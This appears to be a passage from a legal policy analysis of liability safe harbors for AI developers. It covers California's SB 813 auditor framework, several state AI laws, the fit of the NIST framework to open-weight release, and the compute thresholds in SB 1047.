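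The politics may have mattered more. The protection had angered consumer groups and plaintiffs' lawyers without winning over the industry's main lobbyists. The Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill even when it contained the full affirmative defense. TechNet wanted California to rely on established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. McNerney also gave up little by dropping the presumption, which mostly restated existing law and so did little for developers. The Appropriations Committee then approved the bill 5 to 2, and the Senate passed it 31 to 7.

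Once the bill no longer included the protection, TechNet complained that it lacked "clear incentives." Fathom still supported the bill but put more weight on reputation, arguing that a certifier's approval would give companies an advantage over their competitors and produce a race to the top. This may be true of a company that sells AI to hospitals or banks. A nonprofit that gives away its weights has less to gain from a good reputation, though it may still want one to attract donors.

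The bill changed again in June 2026. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes two proposed sets of voluntary standards. Ordinary auditors would check whether an AI system met the minimum requirements of state law. Independent verification organizations, or IVOs, which the committee called "super-auditors," would check whether a system well exceeded those requirements. The committee's July amendments added the clause that lets an audit count as evidence in a lawsuit.

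In late August, McNerney also cut both sets of standards and the seven-member commission that was to write them. The Chamber of Commerce had doubted that seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI, and the Assembly's appropriations staff had expected the plan to cost tens of millions of dollars.

### What California enacted

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), mostly governs who may call themselves an IVO. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how organizations can apply, what qualifications they need, and when to suspend or end their status. IVOs must report on their standards and methods every year. The law doesn't provide for certificates, so it has no procedure for decertifying a model, and the state can act only against the IVO. No one has to hire an IVO, and SB 813 expressly avoids requiring an audit, although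 *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements."

In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows a standard "identified" under the law is relevant but not conclusive. As under Illinois's SB 315, either side could use the audit as evidence, but it would not give the developer immunity or a favorable presumption.

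The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that the clause's "identified standards" were undefined and that courts could come to expect voluntary audits. The objection about definitions is fair, because the August amendments removed the duty to develop standards but kept the clause that refers to them. Working groups will help the agency identify standards, but the law doesn't specify how a court should decide which ones count.

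Courts may also have to decide what counts as an audit. In a letter supporting the bill, Anthropic distinguished audits, which check a company's internal controls, from the technical assessments of models that IVOs can perform. A technical assessment would usually show more about whether A's model could help C attack D. The clause mentions only audits, so A and D might argue about whether it covers an IVO's tests of the model. Either way, a judge could admit the tests under the ordinary rules of evidence.

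The rules on independence changed just before the final vote. On August 24, the text still barred an IVO from any financial dependence on the company it assessed. Two days later, McNerney replaced this with a ban on operational or management dependence. An IVO may now accept payment at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must also ensure that financial relationships don't affect its judgment.

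A complete ban on financial dependence might have been unworkable, since someone has to pay IVOs and the state isn't offering to. But a fixed fee doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An IVO that gets 60% of its income from A will worry about losing A's business next year, even though this year's fee is certain. The agency could address this in its criteria, for example by limiting how much of an IVO's income may come from one client. The conflict is also less dangerous than it was in 2025, because a lenient assessment no longer gives A a defense against D.

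Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. According to the governor's office, it creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version, under which auditors would enroll with the Government Operations Agency and meet minimum standards when performing audits under state law. Business groups criticized that version, arguing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked standard procedures and rules of conduct. Their criticism is also a reason to set up a registry before requiring audits or basing legal protection on them.

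CIO Dive reported that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology saw the two laws as a first step toward a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but called California's laws a step in the right direction. The Senate's August 30 analysis listed only one remaining opponent, the Business Software Alliance.

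SB 813 therefore leaves California with approved evaluators but no safe harbor. A future legislature could add one with a single clause giving some legal effect to an IVO's approval. It would then have to settle questions the 2025 versions left open, including what happens to copies of a decertified model and whether an altered version keeps the original's certification.

Other governments are considering the same kind of organization. TechNet's letter to the Assembly committee cites an IVO proposal in Ohio, HB 628, and a pilot program in Connecticut, SB 5, as similar but distinct frameworks. TechNet complained that developers might face conflicting sets of best practices, and it didn't mention protection from lawsuits in either state. In Congress, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would license IVOs to audit frontier developers and require those developers to hire one.

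## Compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care

Under California's SB 813, an audit is only evidence that a developer was careful. Courts have long treated compliance with safety standards the same way. Some legislatures have tried to give compliance more weight by presuming that a company that follows a recognized standard took reasonable care or by making compliance a defense.

### *The T.J. Hooper*

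American courts treat following an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York still ruled against the tugs' owner. Hand accepted that custom is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts have the last word. The case was about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but American courts have applied its reasoning throughout negligence law. Compliance with a regulation is usually not conclusive either, because a regulation often sets only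 a minimum and may be out of date.

Suppose a developer sued for negligence had followed the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. The developer's expert can testify to that. The plaintiff's expert can reply that the developer never tested the model with its safeguards removed, that the test would have cost $50,000, and that any careful developer would have run it. The jury could side with the plaintiff even if no other developer ran the test.

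A statute can help a developer by naming a framework in advance, so that the developer no longer has to persuade the jury that following it is evidence of reasonable care. It can also create a presumption of reasonable care, though this adds little when the plaintiff already has the burden of proof. A complete defense would change the law far more, because a plaintiff who proved that the entire industry and its standard had fallen short of reasonable care would still lose. Doctors already have something like this protection, since courts in most malpractice cases let customary medical practice define reasonable care, but medicine has had much longer than AI to develop its customs.

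### The cybersecurity laws that came first

The main model for such a defense is Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, which covers companies that lose personal data to hackers. When victims sue in tort over inadequate security, the company has an affirmative defense if it maintained and followed a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework. Recognized frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is separate from its AI framework, and the ISO 27000 standards. The program can be simpler at a small company or one with less sensitive data, and a company has a year to adapt when its framework changes. The defense doesn't apply to contract claims.

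Other states have since passed their own versions. Utah's 2021 law withholds the defense from a company that knew of a specific threat, failed to act in a reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result. Connecticut's law, passed the same year, bars only punitive damages and makes an exception for gross negligence. In 2025 Texas barred punitive damages against businesses with fewer than 250 employees that maintain a suitable cybersecurity program. The smallest of these businesses can qualify with simple measures such as password policies and staff training.

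There is little evidence that these laws work. Ohio's has been in force for eight years, but few if any reported cases address what a company must do to earn the defense. No well-known study shows that companies improved their security because of the law.

The lack of court decisions has several possible explanations. Many data breach suits end early because victims can't show a concrete injury or because the company settles. A company that invokes the defense also has to show how its security worked, which means giving plaintiffs records it might prefer to withhold. The defense could still reduce settlements without appearing in a judgment, but a legislator who wants to copy Ohio's law for AI has no record of success to cite.

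The analogy is also weaker for open weights than for AI in general, because a company with a data breach can repair its own network, but A can't repair the copies of its model that others have downloaded. Under an exception like Utah's, A and D would have to argue about whether A could still have done anything useful.

### What the states wrote for AI

The table compares the AI laws of four states. Colorado and Utah each have two entries because Colorado replaced its first law and Utah has two separate provisions.

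| Law | Standard | Who benefits | Does it work against injured people? | Open-model clause | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | For the presumption, the act's own duties; for the defense, fixing the violation and following the NIST framework and ISO 42001, or an equivalent | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | No, only against the attorney general | None | Repealed before it took effect |
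| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | None; compliance is not a defense | Developers whose systems others use in unintended ways | Partly, in discrimination suits | None, but it excludes some original developers | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | None for the presumption; for the defense, finding the violation by testing or other listed means | Anyone the attorney general sues under the act | No | None, but it has a defense for misuse by others | In force since January 1, 2026 |
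| Utah SB 226 (2025) | Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Businesses that use generative AI with consumers | No, only against enforcement actions | None | In force since May 2025 |
| Utah HB 452 (2025) | Filing a safety policy and following it | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Apparently only in cases about professional licensing | None | In force since May 2025 |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | For the presumption, the bill's own duties, which a developer could meet through the NIST framework or ISO 42001 | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | No, only against the attorney general | None | Vetoed March 24, 2025 |

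None of these laws gives A a general defense to a negligence suit like D's. Ohio's cybersecurity law is a much closer precedent for protecting developers from suits by injured people than the presumptions in Colorado or Texas, which don't provide that protection.

### Colorado's presumption and its repeal

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) addressed discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination from a system's "intended and contracted uses." They also had to give deployers, the businesses that use the systems, documents about the training data, testing and known limitations.

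In a suit by the attorney general, the court would presume that a developer had used reasonable care if it had "complied with this section" and with the attorney general's rules. But the section begins with the duty of reasonable care, so read literally, it would require a developer to show that it was careful before the court could presume it. To decide whether a developer had complied, a court would probably have looked only at the documents and notices.

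The act also gave an affirmative defense to a developer that discovered and cured a violation. The developer had to find the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to be otherwise in compliance with both the NIST framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, or with an equivalent. The developer had to prove all of this. The defense was fairly demanding, since following the framework without fixing the violation wasn't enough.

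The act limited its presumption and defense to the attorney general's enforcement actions and did not change other claims, so neither protection would have affected a private suit. The act also did not let people sue over violations.

The act had no exception for open models, and its duties would have covered a developer that gave its system away. Some of those duties would have been hard for A to perform. For example, if A learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and "all known deployers," but A knows few of the people who use its weights. A later bill, which never became law, would have excluded anyone who offers a system with open model weights from the definition of a developer, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary. This exemption would not have required any testing.

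Colorado's law never took effect. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that the legislature delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026, and that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay the new law. As of November 20, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the new law's start date as January 1, 2027.

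The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of care, the presumption and the link to NIST. In their place it requires notices to consumers, documents for deployers and a chance for people to ask for human review of a decision. It provides twice that compliance is not a defense under other laws. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the law firm Goodwin expects businesses to keep using AI governance frameworks to show that they took reasonable care. They would then use the framework as ordinary evidence, as A would in D's suit.

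The state attorney general's office has announced that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that such a statement doesn't bind the office later and asked for it to be added to the rules. The objection is fair, since a company can't rely on a promise that the next attorney general may ignore. But the law already gives companies 60 days to cure most violations, under a provision that expires in 2030.

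### A limit on private claims in Colorado's new law

Unlike its predecessor, the new law limits what injured people can recover from developers. When someone sues under Colorado's discrimination laws over an automated decision, the court must divide fault between developers and deployers. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

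Suppose B retrains A's model to rank job applicants, and C, an employer, uses B's version. It rejects D because of a disability. A court awards D $100,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to C and 40% to B. Unless existing law makes C responsible for B's share too, D can collect only $60,000 from C and must seek the rest from B. If B has gone out of business, D loses $40,000.

A probably owes D nothing. The law excludes an earlier developer that made a system commercially available if an unaffiliated person then changed its intended use. It also excludes the maker of a component if someone else built it into a decision-making system without the maker's "actual knowledge." The component exclusion might protect a nonprofit whose release wasn't commercial, but it gives A a reason not to find out what people are building.

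A third exclusion covers technology that communicates with consumers in natural language, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends it for important decisions about people and an acceptable use policy prohibits that use. A developer could therefore come closer to qualifying by adding the prohibition to its license, even if users ignored it.

These provisions don't mention open models, but they would help a releaser more than SB 24-205's presumption would. They also require less of it, since A wouldn't have to test anything to qualify. However, the law leaves intact any separate liability a developer has under state law, and it specifically preserves product liability law. D's original $10 million negligence claim would still go ahead.

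### Texas: a presumption without conditions

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA, or HB 149) creates a presumption "that a person used reasonable care as required under this chapter," and the person doesn't have to do anything to earn it. The presumption has very little effect, because the chapter's main prohibitions on private companies cover intentional conduct, such as building a system with the aim of encouraging suicide or with the intent to discriminate, so a company that was merely careless wouldn't violate them.

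Under the act, a defendant isn't liable if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing or following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through internal review also counts, but only if the defendant substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognized framework. A company that finds the violation by testing its model therefore doesn't need to follow the NIST profile. Read literally, the defense doesn't require the company to fix what it finds, whereas Colorado's did. A separate provision blocks a suit if the company cures the violation within 60 days of a notice from the attorney general and documents the cure.

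For a developer that releases a model, the most valuable defense is the one for misuse. Under Texas law, a defendant isn't liable if "another person uses the artificial intelligence system affiliated with the defendant" in a prohibited way. If someone used another developer's version of the model to encourage people to harm themselves, Texas couldn't collect a penalty from the original developer for that person's conduct. The penalty for a violation that can't be cured is $80,000 to $200,000.

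Only the attorney general can sue for violations of the act, and the defense applies only in those suits. It is reasonable there, because a state shouldn't punish one party for another's bad intent. In a tort statute, the same words would protect anyone who releases a model from nearly every serious claim, since those claims would almost always involve misuse by someone else.

The official code of the Texas Legislature gives January 1, 2026 as the law's effective date. The law also created a sandbox, in which approved companies can test AI systems without some of the usual licenses. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* calls the sandbox a safe harbor, but notes that the law's core prohibitions still apply to participants. The sandbox would suit a hosted model better than an open one, because participants may test a system only for a limited time and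 on a limited basis, and A cannot end a test of weights it has published.

### Virginia's two presumptions

Virginia's HB 2094 would have given the voluntary NIST framework more legal weight than any other law in the table does. Under the final version of the bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), a court would presume that a system that conformed to the framework, ISO 42001 or a similar standard met the act's related requirements. The court would in turn presume that a developer that met those requirements had used reasonable care.

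As in Colorado, the presumption of care applied only in suits brought by the attorney general, and nobody else could sue under the bill. The penalties were also low, at most $1,000 for an ordinary violation and $10,000 for a willful one, plus costs.

An earlier draft of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), a House committee's version from January, would have given a deployer the presumption only if an independent auditor had also examined the system for bias and checked how the company governed it. The attorney general would have identified the qualified auditors. The final text dropped the audit, so a deployer could have qualified for the presumption through its own policies and assessments.

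The bill had no clause for open models, but A would rarely have needed one, because the bill covered only systems "specifically intended" to make important decisions about people, or to be a substantial factor in them. It wouldn't normally have covered a general-purpose model. If B turned A's model into a hiring tool, the main duties would fall on B. When several developers contributed directly to a system, each was responsible only for its own work.

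Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24, 2025. Steptoe's *Virginia High-Risk AI Bill Vetoed* reports that Youngkin thought its framework was burdensome and would harm innovation. The House sustained the veto on April 2, according to Plural Policy (2025), a legislation tracker. The presumptions evidently weren't enough to make the new duties acceptable to the governor.

### Utah's narrower protections

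Utah hasn't adopted a general standard of care for AI. Under its 2024 AI Policy Act, a company can't defend itself against a consumer protection charge by blaming generative AI for the violation. In 2025 the legislature added a safe harbor to its disclosure rules. The state can't bring an enforcement action under those rules against a business whose AI clearly discloses, at the start of a conversation and throughout it, that it isn't human.

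HB 452, also from 2025, covers mental health chatbots. A supplier has an affirmative defense if it writes a detailed safety policy, files it with the state's consumer protection division and follows it. The policy must cover topics such as testing before release and the involvement of licensed therapists. The defense applies in civil and administrative actions, but it appears to be aimed at accusations of practicing without a license, so a patient with an ordinary injury claim could probably still sue.

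If B built a chatbot on A's model, B would have to write and file the policy and keep records of the foundation models it used, meaning the general-purpose models underlying its product. Those records could help an injured patient trace the product back to A, which is often difficult with open weights.

### Why the NIST framework fits a releaser poorly

The NIST framework has four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage. An organization sets policies and assigns responsibility, describes the system and its setting, tests the system for the risks identified, and then decides what to do about them. NIST doesn't issue certificates or set a pass mark. Each organization decides how much risk it will tolerate, although NIST advises halting development or deployment if the risks are unacceptable.

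A can do the first part as well as any other developer, but its trouble starts with mapping, when it is supposed to document the system's intended purposes, its users and the settings in which they will deploy it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can describe its patients and what happens if the tool is wrong, while A can write only that people may use its model for almost anything.

The same problem affects measurement. The framework calls for testing a system under conditions similar to those in which people will use it. A doesn't know that B will retrain the model to recommend drug doses, so it has no reason to test the model's dosing advice. A could test for obvious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, but the framework doesn't specify which of the many possible uses a releaser has to cover.

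Managing is harder still. An organization is supposed to monitor the system after deployment, respond to incidents and be able to deactivate it if it performs badly, but A can't monitor or deactivate the copies that other people run.

A could never conform if a court applied the framework strictly, but under a loose application it could write "unknown" under context of use and "not possible" under monitoring and still claim the protection. Colorado's repealed defense required A to be "in compliance" with the framework, while the Texas defense requires only substantial compliance. The Texas wording would let a judge overlook steps that A couldn't take, but those steps would protect D the most.

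The framework recognizes that different organizations handle different stages of an AI system's life. On that view, A should do what it can before release, and B and C should deal with their own uses. But neither this division of responsibility nor the one in Europe's Product Liability Directive helps D when B is anonymous.

### A profile for open release

A supporter of these laws could reply that NIST expects people to adapt its framework to particular technologies or industries, and calls each adaptation a profile. A profile for open release could replace questions about the model's eventual use with questions A can answer before release, such as what the model can do after someone has tampered with it.

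NIST doesn't appear to have published a profile for open-weight release. The Generative AI Profile lists 12 types of risk and more than 200 suggested actions, but it covers hosted and open models together. NIST came closer in January 2025, when its second draft of voluntary guidelines on the misuse of powerful models added material on how developers of open models could apply them. Because the draft addresses misuse, it wouldn't cover an honest mistake in B's medical software.

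Organizations outside government have been more specific. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley wrote a profile that applies the NIST framework to general-purpose models. They advise a developer that plans to publish its weights to offer controlled access first, and to publish them only after enough time has passed without substantial harm. In 2023, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, published guidance that varies with how a developer releases its model, including whether the release is open.

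A judge could check from the dates whether A followed the Berkeley advice. But a legislature would have to decide how long the trial period must last and what counts as a substantial harm. A startup may also find it expensive to host a model for months before giving it away.

A might already be able to use such a document in Texas, because the internal review defense accepts any "nationally or internationally recognized" framework. The Texas act doesn't define recognition, so A and the attorney general could argue about whether a university's profile qualifies. Colorado's repealed law seems to have had a better approach. It would have let the attorney general settle the question by designating a framework, and let the state reject one that was too easy to satisfy.

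Even with a good profile, it would be unclear which version counts. The Colorado and Texas laws both refer to the most recent version of NIST's documents, but don't specify whether that means the latest version when the model was released or when the injury occurred. NIST can also revise the documents for political reasons. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI framework, so the legal standard in a state that relies on the framework may change without a vote by its legislature.

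A grace period like Ohio's would help A with its next model but not with copies of the old one. The fairest rule would probably judge A's testing by the version of the standard in force when A published the weights, and its later warnings to users by the version in force when they were due.

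## Protection for models below a capability or compute threshold

The standards discussed so far measure how careful a developer was, while a threshold sorts models by how dangerous they are likely to be. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, so somebody has to test the model or predict its abilities. Other thresholds use a more easily measured substitute, usually training compute, training cost, or the developer's revenue.

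Most thresholds so far simply exempt developers of models below them from duties to the state. If a legislature used one to define a liability safe harbor, developers of smaller models would qualify without doing anything. California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to set either a capability or a compute threshold, because legislators tried both before the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

### SB 1047's limited duty exemption

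State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in February to prevent disasters such as mass-casualty weapon attacks and cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million in damage. Its April 16 version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computing power to match the expected performance of a 10^26-operation model from 2024. It required developers to protect covered models from theft and misuse, be able to shut them down, and write and follow a safety protocol.

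A developer could escape most of these duties by determining that its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption." (An earlier draft called this a "positive safety determination" and required every developer to consider whether it could make one.) The developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A model met this standard if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that already had an exemption, and would be no more capable in general. The developer then had to certify the basis for its decision to a new state office, under penalty of perjury.

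This test suited open-weight models better than most safe harbor conditions do. A capability counted as hazardous even if it would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out, so a developer couldn't have qualified by testing only a version that refused harmful requests.

The rule for honest mistakes suited open-weight models less well. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary requirements. These steps would do little about a model whose weights the developer had already published.

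The exemption was not a liability safe harbor. The attorney general was to enforce the bill, its final text preserved existing rights to sue, and D's $10 million loss was far too small for the bill to cover. At most, the exemption would have made it harder for a victim to use California's presumption against violators of safety statutes, since an exempt developer would have had fewer duties to violate.

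### Why the exemption disappeared

On June 5 the California Legislature softened the standard to "reasonable assurance" and specified that this didn't mean certainty. Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption. Its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), gives two reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers had to make the determination before training, when there was no model to test. The committee added that the bill assumed models above the compute threshold were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them.

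The Chamber overstated its case. Developers did not have to claim the exemption, and the ordinary duties lasted only until a model received it, so a developer could have trained its model under those duties, tested it and then claimed the exemption. The committee's reason is stronger, but it relies heavily on a rough proxy. A LessWrong post, *thoughts on sb 1047*, argued that removing the exemption made the bill more costly without improving safety. That is probably true of models well behind the leading ones. For a model close to having dangerous capabilities, though, the exemption would have left the most important judgment to the company that wanted to release it.

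The June 5 version also dropped the similar-performance test and covered a model only if it had used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power would have cost more than $100 million. Transformer quoted Wiener as explaining that "we're not looking to cover startups." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the bill would cover less as computing became cheaper. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a developer could exceed the compute threshold by about 40% and still not be covered.

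The final version had no exemption for harmless models. Every developer of a covered model had to test it and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor each year. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive," much like an audit under SB 813.

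### Who answers for a modified model

The bill also had to settle when B's changes made the model B's responsibility instead of A's.

| Version of SB 1047 | Models covered | Exemption for models without hazardous capabilities | When responsibility passed from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16, 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Yes | Only if B trained an entirely independent model |
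| June 5, 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Yes | When B's fine-tuning used more than 25% of A's training compute |
| June 2024 committee amendments | Same | No | When B's fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August 2024 (final) | Same | No | When B's fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million |

The April rule would have kept A responsible however much further training B did. Under the 25% rule, A had to give B enough information to work out where the threshold was. The committee's fixed number was simpler, but it would have made A answer for a huge range of changes by other people, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. OpenAI had indicated that fine-tuning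 could start to change a model's behavior after about 200,000 tokens, roughly one 65-millionth as many.

But a much lower line would have made it too easy for A to escape responsibility. If a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning made B responsible, A would no longer be responsible for the model once B removed the safeguards, and a victim would have to look for B.

The August amendments added the $10 million condition. Nathan Calvin, whose organization sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning would have no duties as a developer, and that no agency could change the figure. This protected the researchers and small businesses that adapt open models. According to the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill treated any copy or modified version as a derivative of the original, so the original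 developer would still be responsible for their versions.

The text that the California Legislature passed, however, counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy that B fine-tuned for $500 to remove the safeguards, which is the case that matters most for open weights. A court might well have treated this as a drafting error, since the bill also required A's tests to assess the risks of later modifications. The bill had a second gap. If B's fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost less than $10 million, B would not have become a developer and its model would not have been a derivative of A's. At Clark's price, that much computing costs $21 million, so the gap would have opened once prices fell by a little more than half.

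### The open-source objections and the veto

Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* argued that developers would need superhuman foresight to prevent misuse of altered models, so they would keep their models closed. It quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who also predicted that developers would do this, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who thought the bill would "shackle open-source development." Researchers from more than 20 institutions worried about losing access to models they study.

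Amendments addressed some of the objections. The June text made clear that A didn't have to be able to shut down copies it had released under an open license. Mowshowitz thought this was, if anything, too generous, because open release is risky precisely because the developer can't shut down those copies. The August amendments clarified that A would be liable for a disaster only if its model had materially enabled it, so A could defend itself by showing that C would have managed just as well without the model.

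The main objection still applied, because A had to take reasonable care over versions it would never see. Since anyone can fine-tune away a model's safeguards, A could have released a very capable model with confidence only if the model lacked the dangerous ability itself. The bill might therefore have eventually stopped some open releases. Its supporters could reply that it should stop the release of a model that would help people build biological weapons. In 2024, however, the committee put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used for any existing model, so the bill wouldn't yet have affected any of the open models its critics were using.

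Both houses passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention open models. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

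Compute thresholds do have the weakness described in the first criticism, but it is a poor reason to leave large models uncovered too. The similar-performance test that legislators dropped in June would have covered some models that needed less computing power, but not specialized ones with poor general scores. The second criticism is less useful for open weights, because A doesn't know where people will use its model.

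### Estimating a model's training compute

Whether a model falls below a compute line is usually easy to estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter.

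Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10^25. These are about the sizes of two models in Meta's Llama 3 family from 2024.

Many newer open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Suppose a developer releases such a model in 2026 with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active at a time, trained on 30 trillion tokens. The formula should count only the active parameters, which gives 7.2 × 10^24 operations. A regulator who counted all of them would get 1.8 × 10^26.

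| Model | Estimated training compute | EU line at 10^25 | American line at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 1 trillion parameters, 40 billion active (hypothetical) | 7.2 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

The model with the most parameters is below both the EU and American compute thresholds. Only the 405-billion-parameter model exceeds the EU threshold, above which a model can't use the AI Act's open-source exemption. Its developer would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed the American threshold.

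The formula works best for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pre-training compute as an early measure that has become less informative, because developers now gain more from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer when answering.

### Lines that protect opposite ends

SB 1047 would have exempted every model in the table. Illinois's SB 3444 used almost the same threshold for the opposite purpose. The Illinois General Assembly text gave immunity only to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations or over $100 million in computing costs. None of the three models exceeds 10^26 operations, and at Clark's price even the 405-billion-parameter model would have cost only about $27 million.

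The two bills would also have given developers opposite incentives. A company planning to use 1.5 × 10^26 operations could have avoided SB 1047 by stopping early. Under SB 3444, a company planning to stop at 9 × 10^25 could have crossed the threshold for about $7 million more, and might have thought immunity from claims over catastrophic harm was worth the money.

Suppose instead that a legislature gave immunity to every developer that stayed below 10^26. If A had released any of the models in the table, D's claim would fall from $4 million to nothing, even if A had run no tests. Legislators chose 10^26 with catastrophes in mind, but a much weaker model may be able to help C cause a $10 million loss. A capability threshold can have the same defect. SB 1047 treated the ability to conduct cyberattacks as hazardous only if the damage to critical infrastructure could reach $500 million, so a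 model that was very useful for smaller attacks could have counted as not hazardous.

### How a model below the line can become dangerous

*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that training thresholds work only if the models below them don't become dangerous. The developer of an open-weight model can't ensure that, because other people can improve the model after release. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used for pre-training. Someone running the model can also get better results by letting it run longer or by choosing the best of many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none of them counts this later computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it. That might work for a company that hosts its own model and can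 limit each user, but an open-weight developer can't know how much computing power other people will use to run the model.

A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation, and keep much of the larger model's performance. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of such text takes about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, roughly one two-thousandth of the American threshold. A legislature could add the larger model's compute to the total, but an injured person would then have to find out which larger model the developer had used. A performance test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the model was made.

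Fixed thresholds also become outdated. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." The Assembly committee noted that a threshold can also become too strict, since models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless. An exemption from paperwork can become too broad or too narrow, but a fixed liability safe harbor would mostly err against victims, because it would cover more capable models every year.

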